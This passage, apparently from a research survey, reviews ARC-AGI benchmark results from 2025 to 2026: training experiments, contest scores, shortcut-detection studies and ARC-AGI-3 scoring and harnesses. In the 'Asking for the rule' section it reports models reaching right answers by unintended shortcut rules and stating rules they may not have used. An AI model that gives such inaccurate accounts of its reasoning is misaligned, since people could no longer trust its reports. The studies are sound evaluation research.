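Thang and Phuong tried to improve NVARC by training it further on real and generated puzzles. The scores below are for the semi-private puzzles.

| Further training | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 4 |
| Real public puzzles | 31.72% | 22 |
| Real puzzles and all 95,993 generated ones | 28.61% | 1 |
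| 36,000 generated puzzles covering all grid sizes, and some real ones | 26.88% | 2 |

All six versions trained with generated puzzles scored below the average for training on real puzzles alone. Most had only one run, and the training schedules differed, so the table is weak evidence that generated puzzles do harm. It is better evidence that they did not help much.

In one of these experiments, further training on the 36,000 puzzles raised the model's accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator from 5.8% to 61.7%. But on real evaluation puzzles, its score went from 9 correct out of 47 to 8.

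The puzzles made from the 12,000 rules do not resemble ARC's, despite the careful checks on the rules. Every input includes a strip of cells that assigns roles to six colours, and 83.5% of the outputs are smaller than their inputs, compared with 23.4% in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. A model can learn such regularities without getting better at ARC. Zhao and colleagues' generators, by contrast, reproduce the rules of real puzzles. Their network also started untrained, whereas NVARC had already been trained on about 94,000 synthetic puzzles and may have had little left to gain from more.

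### A symbolic program at a fraction of a cent

AlexNot, the non-neural program search that Case and Danger combined with NVARC, looks for a short program that accurately explains the demonstrations, an approach framed as data compression. An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and varies the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on core knowledge such as objects and symmetry, guide the search. AlexNot returns a set of possible answers with approximate probabilities.

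On its own, AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Icecuber had scored 1.6% on the semi-private ones. AlexNot needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. It finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest computer, leaving nearly all of the twelve hours for NVARC.

Case and Danger take the combined score of 31.53% as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone. This is plausible because the two make different kinds of mistakes, but the score is only 2.6 points above NVARC's average of 28.96%. Scores typically vary by 2 points between runs, so establishing a gain would take several runs with and without AlexNot.

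### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that Tufa Labs came second. The four teams above 85% shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI grand prize. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize was due to go to the top scorer in any case because this was the last official contest on ARC-AGI-2.

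A year earlier the winning score had been 24.03%. The 2026 entries ran for at most twelve hours, without internet access, on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, a commercial model that runs in data centres. Offline entries came within about 5 points of that score, but on a different hidden set.

The jump was partly due to new, capable reasoning models that anyone can download. Thang and Phuong's experiments on the semi-private puzzles show how much the score then depended on the way entrants used them.

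| System | How it solves a puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, further trained, with better scheduling | Predicts the grid | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasons, then predicts the grid | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with a revised procedure | Reasons, predicts the grid, then writes a program | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reasons, and checks programs with a tool | 56.67% |
| Frieder's agents, based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Write, test and revise programs | 87.22% |

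Qwen3.8-27B had twelve hours on the contest computer to solve 240 puzzles with about 340 test inputs, which left about 62,000 tokens per input. In a test on public puzzles with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model finished its reasoning in 176 of 344 attempts, and 62% of those answers were right. When it reached the limit and had to answer immediately, only 8% were right. Harder puzzles need longer reasoning, so the lack of time explains only part of that difference. Raising the limit to 88,000 tokens in the contest lowered the score to 18.89%, because the model left many inputs unanswered.

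Programs helped partly because they could be checked against the demonstrations. After the model had given its answer grid, Thang and Phuong had it write the same transformation in Python, then ran the program on the demonstrations. In a test on saved attempts, 98 of 344 programs reproduced every demonstration, and 76 of those (78%) also gave the right test answer. Using such programs for the second guess raised the score on the public evaluation puzzles from 38.47% to 48.47%. Passing the demonstrations was a less reliable sign of a right answer here than in Li and colleagues' experiments on ARC-AGI-1, where about 9% of programs that passed gave a wrong test answer.

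### From one program to a team of agents

In the procedure just described, the model writes one program at the end of its reasoning. A coding agent instead decides when to write, run and change code, and can use the result of each run in its next step. In Frieder's system, several independent agents build and test programs for the same puzzle, each in its own workspace. Another component, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids.

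For the falling puzzle, one agent might write a program in which cells pile up, while another writes one in which the lower cell replaces the upper. Both programs reproduce all three demonstrations. A vote would be based only on their two different output grids, but a refiner that reads the programs could find that they differ in a case the demonstrations don't cover, and submit one grid for each interpretation.

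The agents use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights, including a large lookup table that can stay outside the graphics processors. Most of the other weights belong to "experts", subnetworks, only a few of which process each token. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the others with three bits per weight. At the usual 16 bits, the roughly 121 billion expert weights would take up about 242 gigabytes, but only 96 gigabytes are available. At three bits, they would take up about 45 gigabytes even before any were removed.

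Thang and Phuong also removed experts from this model and ran it on the same kind of computer, but scored 56.67%. The choice of model therefore can't explain the 30-point difference. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of the agents either, because Frieder also trained the compressed model to imitate the original, made it generate text faster and, for one submission, used weights trained by reinforcement learning on the agents' recorded work.

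The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how Poetiq used commercial models in 2025 to write and repair code for each puzzle in a refinement loop. The 2026 entries showed that such methods could work offline, with a model small enough to run on the contest computer.

### What was left for augmentation

NVARC would not work without altered copies, but the systems that overtook it rely on them much less. During the test, Thang and Phuong's best system based on Qwen3.8-27B only changes the order of the demonstration pairs for the second attempt. Frieder's summary of the agents mentions programs, model compression and reinforcement learning but not altered copies, though they may have been used in training. News reports of Chen's win don't describe the system, so they don't show whether augmentation contributed to the 91.25%.

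Systems that solve puzzles by writing programs rely less on altered copies of each puzzle, because running a program on the demonstrations exposes many of the errors that voting across those copies would otherwise have to remove. Running the program also produces the final grid without copying mistakes.

Networks trained from scratch still depend on altered copies, and they improved too. Faisal mentions one with 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than any 2025 entry but more than 50 points behind the leaders.

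### The argument over practice

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, experience counts against a system, so NVARC's 104,539 practice puzzles count heavily against it. That is about a hundred times the size of ARC-AGI-2's public training set, whereas people can take the test without any practice. Vakde therefore ignores systems that use "tons of synthetic data" when judging how efficiently a solver learns, and considers ARC far from solved by that measure.

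The usual reply is that entrants never see the private puzzles. ARC Prize's contest rules require them to publish their code before they receive their private scores, so entrants cannot use those scores to adjust it. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that their generated examples reveal nothing about the evaluation puzzles, because their programs cover only the training puzzles.

This reply deals with memorised answers, but the objection is about the amount of practice. A student who has worked through 100,000 exercises may pass an exam of entirely new questions without showing much about how quickly they learn. In Zhao and colleagues' own results, practising the rules of the training puzzles doubled their network's score on puzzles with other rules. The network generalised to rules it had not practised, but it needed many generated examples to do so.

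In Thang and Phuong's experiment, a tenfold improvement on one family of generated puzzles brought no improvement on real ones, which supports the critics' view that practice builds skill at a particular kind of puzzle. Vakde also points out that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles already occurs in the training set. If so, the hidden puzzles test whether a system can combine familiar ideas into a new rule, and a system that has practised those ideas in thousands of combinations has an advantage that the score doesn't show.

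Practice on puzzles explains less of the reasoning models' performance. Thang and Phuong trained Qwen3.8-27B on 37,201 puzzles, nearly all of them synthetic, to answer without reasoning first. It scored 2.08% on the semi-private puzzles, barely more than the 1.5% that ARC Prize had measured for the original model with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on and no extra practice, the original scored 26.81%. Reasoning during the test therefore raised the score far more than this kind of practice did. But the comparison doesn't rule out earlier practice, because Alibaba, the model's developer, may have included ARC puzzles or discussions of them in the original training.

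Some training even made the model worse. In another experiment, the training data included about 1,300 explanations of puzzles, written with knowledge of the answers. The resulting model got 9 of 172 public test inputs right, compared with 37 for a version trained only on its own successful reasoning. It began 149 of its attempts with "Solution summary", and all 149 were wrong. Thang and Phuong suggest that it had learned to state a rule without first looking for one, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

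Engineers also gain experience with the puzzles, and Chollet's definition takes this into account. By 2026 they had known the puzzle format for seven years. The Decoder reports that when an observer objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real problems, the company replied that the solver was specialised but the broader system behind it was designed for general use. Testing the solver on hidden ARC puzzles can't settle this disagreement, because its engineers had prepared for that kind of puzzle. A fairer test of Poetiq's claim would be to run the same broader system on unfamiliar kinds of problems, with no further work by its engineers.

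## Do right answers rest on the intended rules? Tests from 2023 to 2026

ARC scores only the answer grid, so a solver gets full credit even if it reached the right grid by a rule the designer didn't intend. Such a rule may fail on the next input. Since 2023, several groups have tried to find out how often right answers come from unintended rules.

### Puzzles grouped by concept

Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC to check whether a solver that gets one puzzle right has grasped the idea behind it. A program that solves one counting puzzle may have used some other pattern in the grids, but it is unlikely to find such a pattern in every counting puzzle. ConceptARC therefore has 16 groups of ten handmade puzzles, each group about one concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In one "same and different" puzzle, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape,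 and in another, only the lines that share a direction. In a third, it must copy both halves of a grid if they match, but only the left half if they don't. Every puzzle has three test inputs, for a total of 480.

The puzzles are deliberately easier than ARC's. With three guesses per input, people got 91% right on average, icecuber 51% and GPT-4 19%. People scored above 80% in every group of puzzles, whereas icecuber ranged from 23% on copying to 77% on extending lines to a boundary. Moskvichev and colleagues took the high human scores as a sign that people can apply each concept in many forms. The human average excludes 67 of the 482 recruits because they failed very simple puzzles or wrote empty or nonsensical explanations.

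A few ConceptARC puzzles also have shortcuts, such as copying the test input unchanged. A high score on a group of puzzles makes it unlikely that a solver relied on shortcuts throughout, but it doesn't show which rule the solver used on any one puzzle.

### Asking for the rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models to give both the answer grid and the rule. They then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit every demonstration, and incorrect rules that don't fit. They compared these with rules that people had written in the 2023 ConceptARC study.

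One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed to find the least frequent colour numbers, sort them in ascending order and return the second one, or the only one if there was just one. These invented rows show how that can work:

```
           input        output

pair 1     2 5 7        5
pair 2     8 6 3        6
pair 3     1 1 4 9 9    4

test A     9 5 2        ?
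test B     3 7 4        ?
```

Both rules fit all three pairs, and both give 5 for test A. For test B the middle colour is 7, but Claude's rule gives 4. Claude's rule happened to give the right answer on the real test input. A person looking at coloured squares has no numbers to sort, so they could not have used this rule.

The table shows results with one guess per input. The models could run Python code.

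| | Right grids, puzzles as text | Right grids, puzzles as images | Right text answers with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% |
| People | | 73.0% | 74.0% (images) |

o3 scored slightly higher on text than people did on images. But about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 28% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

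The human figure is uncertain because another 19% of people's right answers came with a missing or unclear rule. Leaving those answers out raises the human share from 7% to 9%. If all of them were based on unintended or incorrect rules, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models read digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take similar shortcuts. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on this, because others had cited high scores on text as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the models' shortcuts weaken that inference even if people would take them too.

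Sorting the rules takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on a sample of 192 rules. Some rules classed as unintended are fairly close to the intended concept. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini recoloured cells that touched a background region reaching the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for containment, but "connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside" and would work on many other grids. Claude's rule about the order of colour numbers is more clearly a shortcut.

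The model also might not have used the rule it stated. The answer grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined, which is consistent with the model having used that rule, but a model could also produce the grid first and describe it afterwards. The stated rules also varied between runs. When each model answered the same 48 inputs three times, its rules fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of the inputs.

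Beger and colleagues did not classify rules from later models, so these percentages describe models from the first half of 2025.

### Seeing and reasoning

With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. O3 stated it for 40% of the inputs and got 29% of the grids right, while Gemini stated it for 24% and got 6% right. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's, such as a wrong grid size, a slightly misplaced object or the wrong number for a colour. Without Python, o3 got only 6% of the image puzzles right. Python probably helped because o3 could use image-processing code to read the picture.

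Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that poor perception explains most of the gap between people and models that read images. They separate seeing from reasoning in two stages:

1. A model describes each picture in words, without access to the other pictures.
2. A model receives all the pictures with their descriptions, works out the rule and answers.

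In the first stage the model can't compare an input with its output, so its descriptions can't give away the rule.

The experiments used three collections related to ARC. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler rules. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two sets of drawings and decides which set a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up. The same model did both stages.

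| Collection and model | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

When GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions for LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's score rose to 82.5%, compared with the 93.0% that GPT-4o scored on its own. Most of the difference between the two models on ACRE therefore came from how well they read the pictures.

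The evidence is weaker for puzzles like ARC's. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed about 80% of Mini-ARC puzzles. Wang and colleagues also read the model's reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles without descriptions and attributed 39 of its 44 failures to perception. But they assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so if the model misread a grid and would have missed the rule anyway, they counted only the misreading. Writing descriptions also gives the model an extra round of processing, and the prompts told it to look for objects, which ARC solvers are supposed to find for themselves.

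Errors in perceiving images also can't explain failures on tasks presented as text, which account for nearly all published ARC scores. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models by 2026 standards, and none of the 2026 studies discussed below repeats the two-stage experiment on newer ones.

Presenting grids as text also causes problems. In early experiments, GPT-4 had trouble following vertical relations in a grid written row by row. The size of the answer may matter too. In ConceptARC, the answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row or column, while a "clean up" puzzle requires a copy of the whole grid without the stray cells. Given the grids as text, o3 got 80% of the counting inputs and 47% of the clean-up inputs right, whereas people got 61% and 89%. Beger and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty producing complex grids. But of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations,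 52% were unintended for clean-up puzzles, compared with 30% on average, so copying errors probably explain only part of the low score.

### Altered puzzles as a probe

Checking whether a solver's answers agree across altered copies of a task can reveal shortcuts without anyone reading the solver's rules. Claude's middle-colour rule fails this test. If 5 and 9 trade places throughout the example above, pair 1 becomes 2 9 7 with the answer 9, but Claude's rule gives 7. Gemini's rule about regions that reach the edge would give consistent answers under any rotation, so these checks can't detect every unintended rule.

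Beger and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-5.2 with the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. Scores averaged over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on ARC tasks had made the model depend on the usual digits, perhaps through numerical shortcuts like Claude's.

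The drop could have other causes. GPT-5.2 was probably trained on far more grids of numbers than grids of punctuation, even apart from ARC, and replacing 0 removes a hint about which cells are background. Shuffling the digits 1 to 9 and leaving 0 alone would keep the familiar digits and the hint, so a drop in that test would be better evidence of numerical shortcuts.

Models may depend less on digits than they did in 2023, when the best model in one study solved about half as many tasks after random symbols replaced the digits. GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 when its digits were replaced, though the two experiments used different symbols and procedures.

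*TsuGO* (2026) tests models on life-and-death problems from the board game Go, in which the solver must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. Rotating or reflecting the board, or swapping both the colours and the player to move, doesn't change which move is best. After the answers were converted back, they matched the models' original moves in an average of 60.0% of cases when the board was rotated by 180 degrees, 64.4% when it was reflected horizontally, and 77.8% when the colours were swapped.

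Some of this inconsistency may arise because models' answers vary even when the question stays the same. When Beger and colleagues repeated unaltered ConceptARC puzzles, o3 was either right all three times or wrong all three times on 81% of the inputs, and Claude on 52%. But this variation should affect rotated and recoloured boards about equally, so the gap between 60% and 78% suggests that these models' answers depend more on orientation than on colour.

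### Scrambled alphabets

The longest dispute over altered problems concerns letter strings. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on most such problems.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave the same problems with a shuffled alphabet printed in each question. Suppose the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then b f z t changes to b f z n. The rule is still "replace the last letter with the next one", but knowing the ordinary alphabet doesn't help.

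People solved 75% of the simplest problems across ordinary, shuffled and symbol-based alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every kind of alphabet, while the models did worse on the unfamiliar ones. On problems with an extra complication, such as a target string in reverse order, people solved 36% and GPT-4 solved 27%.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested 3×3 grids of digits modelled on Raven's matrices:

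| | Digits, gap at bottom right | Symbols instead of digits | Digits, gap anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 did about as well with symbols as with digits, but its score fell 33 points when the gap was moved, even though it correctly located the gap in all nine trials of a separate check. The score possibly fell because a language model can fill a gap at the end by simply continuing the text. The symbol version left out rules about rising or falling digits, because symbols have no natural order. The remaining rules mostly depend on which symbols are the same, whereas letter-string problems depend on the order of the alphabet.

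In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, since the solver has to find positions in an unfamiliar list. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy was then about the same as people's. Of its errors, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reason by analogy but had trouble with counting.

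In their comparison, however, GPT-4 could also reason at length in words when it had access to code, which may have helped by itself. Without code, it had to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. Trouble finding neighbouring letters therefore did not fully explain the errors, although some of Webb and colleagues' problems required a jump of two places.

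In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested newer models on Webb and colleagues' problems, with 600 problems for each step size.

| | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
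| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People (earlier study) | | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4's results show that the weakness found in GPT-3 and GPT-4 on these simple problems is not a general limit of language models. The other models' errors are harder to interpret. Long and colleagues tested only one scrambled alphabet and not the ordinary one, so they can't say how many errors the scrambling caused. The problems had also been public for some time, and the models may have seen them in training. Some results were very uneven. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the strings that contained a wrong letter, although it solved 62.7% of the problems overall. Long and colleagues did not repeat the test with the moved gap.

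### One rule, many inputs

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, present 1,600 new puzzles based on ConceptARC's 16 concepts. A program builds each puzzle from a type of scene, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it might put coloured cells inside and outside a rectangle, select those inside and turn them green. Every puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs, so a partly wrong rule has more chances to fail. Reviewers checked all the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

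The best of the eight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

Two imaginary models with the same 63.5% average help to interpret these figures. The first either applies a puzzle's rule perfectly or gets every input wrong, so it would solve at least one input, and also all ten, on 63.5% of the puzzles. The second has an independent 63.5% chance on each input, so it would solve at least one on practically every puzzle but all ten on only about 1% (0.635¹⁰). Qwen3.5-27B falls between them, so on many puzzles it either had a partly correct rule or made mistakes in applying the right one. The counts can't distinguish between these two explanations, and neither could the smaller experiment in *BDH-CQ*.

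Mondorf and colleagues found that the eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so contamination may have raised the first score. The new puzzles may also be harder. For example, counting puzzles now show the result as stripes painted over the grid instead of as a separate bar. Human scores on both sets would help distinguish these explanations, but they report none for the new puzzles.

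More examples can make a solver much more consistent. VARC, the small vision network, solved all ten inputs for 2% of the puzzles after training on three examples of each, and for 58% after training on 24.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it had read a puzzle's demonstrations. They compared each puzzle with one that used the same action, such as recolouring, and one that used a different action. In the layer with the clearest pattern, the puzzle with the same action had the more similar internal state 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, the figure was 64.5%. The model therefore represents something general about the puzzles, though it groups them more by action than by the designers' concepts. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the model uses this grouping when it answers.

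*PotARCin* tests whether five 2026 models can use a puzzle's rule in five ways: writing it as a program, judging whether new input-output pairs follow it, inventing a pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from an output to an input. On the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the models gave the right answer grid for 63% to 89% of puzzles but passed all five exercises on only 21% to 58%.

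Part of that drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each exercise would pass all five only 44% of the time. Ordinary unreliability explains more of it. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in full, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it did each of the five exercises once, and in 20.2% when it did one typical exercise five times. Most of the failures would thus have appeared without asking for different uses of the rule.

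The models did far worse on 50 new handmade puzzles, passing all five exercises on only 1% to 8% of them. At least one team member other than the designer had solved each puzzle, but the team did not run a formal human study. The models generally ran at low reasoning settings, and neither *PotARCin* nor Mondorf and colleagues tested GPT-6.2, which scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

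## ARC-AGI-3: interactive games and the effect of the harness, 2026

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to find evidence by acting, whereas a grid puzzle gives every solver the same demonstrations.

### Games without instructions

At each turn the player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Depending on the game, the options may include five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so quick reactions don't help. Here is an invented game on a much smaller grid:

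```
start      after key 1    after key 2

0 0 6      0 0 0          0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0          0 0 0
9 0 0      9 0 6          9 6 0
```

Key 1 makes the blocks fall, and key 2 slides them left until something stops them. The level then ends. The player now knows what these two keys do but can't tell whether the goal was to make the blocks touch or to get the 6 to the middle of the bottom row, which may matter in a later level.

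The real games have at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which rewinding creates a "ghost" that repeats the player's previous path. The player has to plan each run so that its ghost will hold a switch open later.

According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only core knowledge, as the grid puzzles do. The designers avoided even conventions such as green for "go". Random play can sometimes solve the easy opening levels, but the designers generally set a limit of one success in 10,000 attempts.

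The design also responds to the concern that practice on public ARC puzzles helps with the hidden ones. Only 25 of the games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The hidden games mostly use mechanics that don't appear in the public ones.

### How people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game once, and a typical attempt took seven minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

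ARC Prize therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. As with ARC-AGI-2, this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried the public game r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed another, bp35. Across the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end.

### Counting actions

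The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the testers who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the system's number of actions, the technical report gives the score for level *l* as

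*S*ₗ = min(1.15, *h*ₗ / *a*ₗ)².

An agent that needs twice the baseline number of actions scores (1/2)² = 25%, and one that needs ten times the baseline scores 1%. An agent scores zero on any level it doesn't complete.

As printed, the formula allows a maximum of 1.15², or 132%, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115%. Fox and colleagues write the formula as min((*h*ₗ / *a*ₗ)², 1.15), which matches the text. The two versions give different results only for agents that beat the baseline.

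Later levels count for more, with level 1 given a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the system completes the first *k*, its score for the game is the smaller of these two numbers:

(1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

(1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The second number is a cap that prevents fast play on early levels from making up for levels the system never finished. The overall score is the average across all games. For a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, which gives these results:

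| Levels completed | Actions per level | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Same as the baseline | 100% |
| All six | Twice the baseline | 25% |
| First four | Twice the baseline | 10/21 × 25% = 11.9% |
| First four | Half the baseline | 47.6% (54.8% without the cap) |

ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, at which point it could earn at most 4% for that level. Only actions in the game count, so a system can reason at length or try thousands of moves in its own simulation without lowering its score.

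ARC Prize adjusted the scoring rules after seeing early results. The baseline had been the second-best tester's performance, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the baseline impossible to match. Because of the cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

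The new rules are slightly more lenient than ARC Prize's description of a 100% score as matching or beating the baseline on every level. In a six-level game, a system that scores 115% on the first five levels can use about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100% overall.

### Why models failed in the spring

On the semi-private games at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. StochasticGoose, a much simpler system by Tufa Labs, had scored 12.58% in a 2025 preview contest, though on only three hidden games. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture and used the predictions to guide its trial and error.

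Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 replays of their games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its sixth action, Opus had identified one key that turned the container and another that poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target.

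The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout. Such comparisons can be useful, but the models wasted actions on moves that made sense only in the older game.

Sometimes a model won a level despite a wrong assumption about the game. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The same could happen to a player who guessed the wrong goal in the invented game above.

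Opus tended to act confidently on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan. In the game ar25, its reasoning included the correct observation that movements were mirrored, but then moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Its official run returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize based this part of the analysis on a separate run that prompted the model to describe its thinking.

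### What the model could remember

These results also depended on the harness, the software that shows a model each frame, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's harness kept each reply, including any notes, for later turns but discarded the model's private reasoning. It dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold no more than 42 frames.

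OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a different arrangement, tested in July. One setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. The other, compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. With both switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. According to OpenAI, the model previously had to work out each game afresh on every turn. OpenAI published no scores for either setting alone, so their separate effects are unknown.

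Lost reasoning may also explain part of GPT-5.5's indecision, because a model without access to its earlier reasoning may reopen questions it has already settled. It is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's failures, since that model's wrong theories persisted from one turn to the next.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms Opus 5's score, at 30.16%, and says there was time to test only the high reasoning setting. But OpenAI's figure comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the official harness.

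There is also no reliable way to convert scores between the two sets. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% are consistent with the technical report.

### Searchable logs and programs of the game

Other developers gave models tools as well as memory. PRO-LONG, by Fox and colleagues at Duke University, records every frame, action and result in a text file. The model can search the file with code, for example to find every action that changed the score. PRO-LONG doesn't summarise the record, so a detail that seemed unimportant is still there if it matters 200 moves later.

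Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, the log added 16 to 21 points for each of three models. Their GPT-5.5 agent scored 41.2% with the log, so it must have scored at least 20% without it. GPT-5.5's official score is 0.43%, which suggests that tools and a longer working memory already helped a lot, although the official score comes from different games. The log helped most in games where the current frame isn't enough to predict what happens next, as in the game with the ghosts. Separate tools for taking notes added little.

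Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced in July, makes the model write each game as a program. The process has four steps:

1. The model writes a function that takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid.
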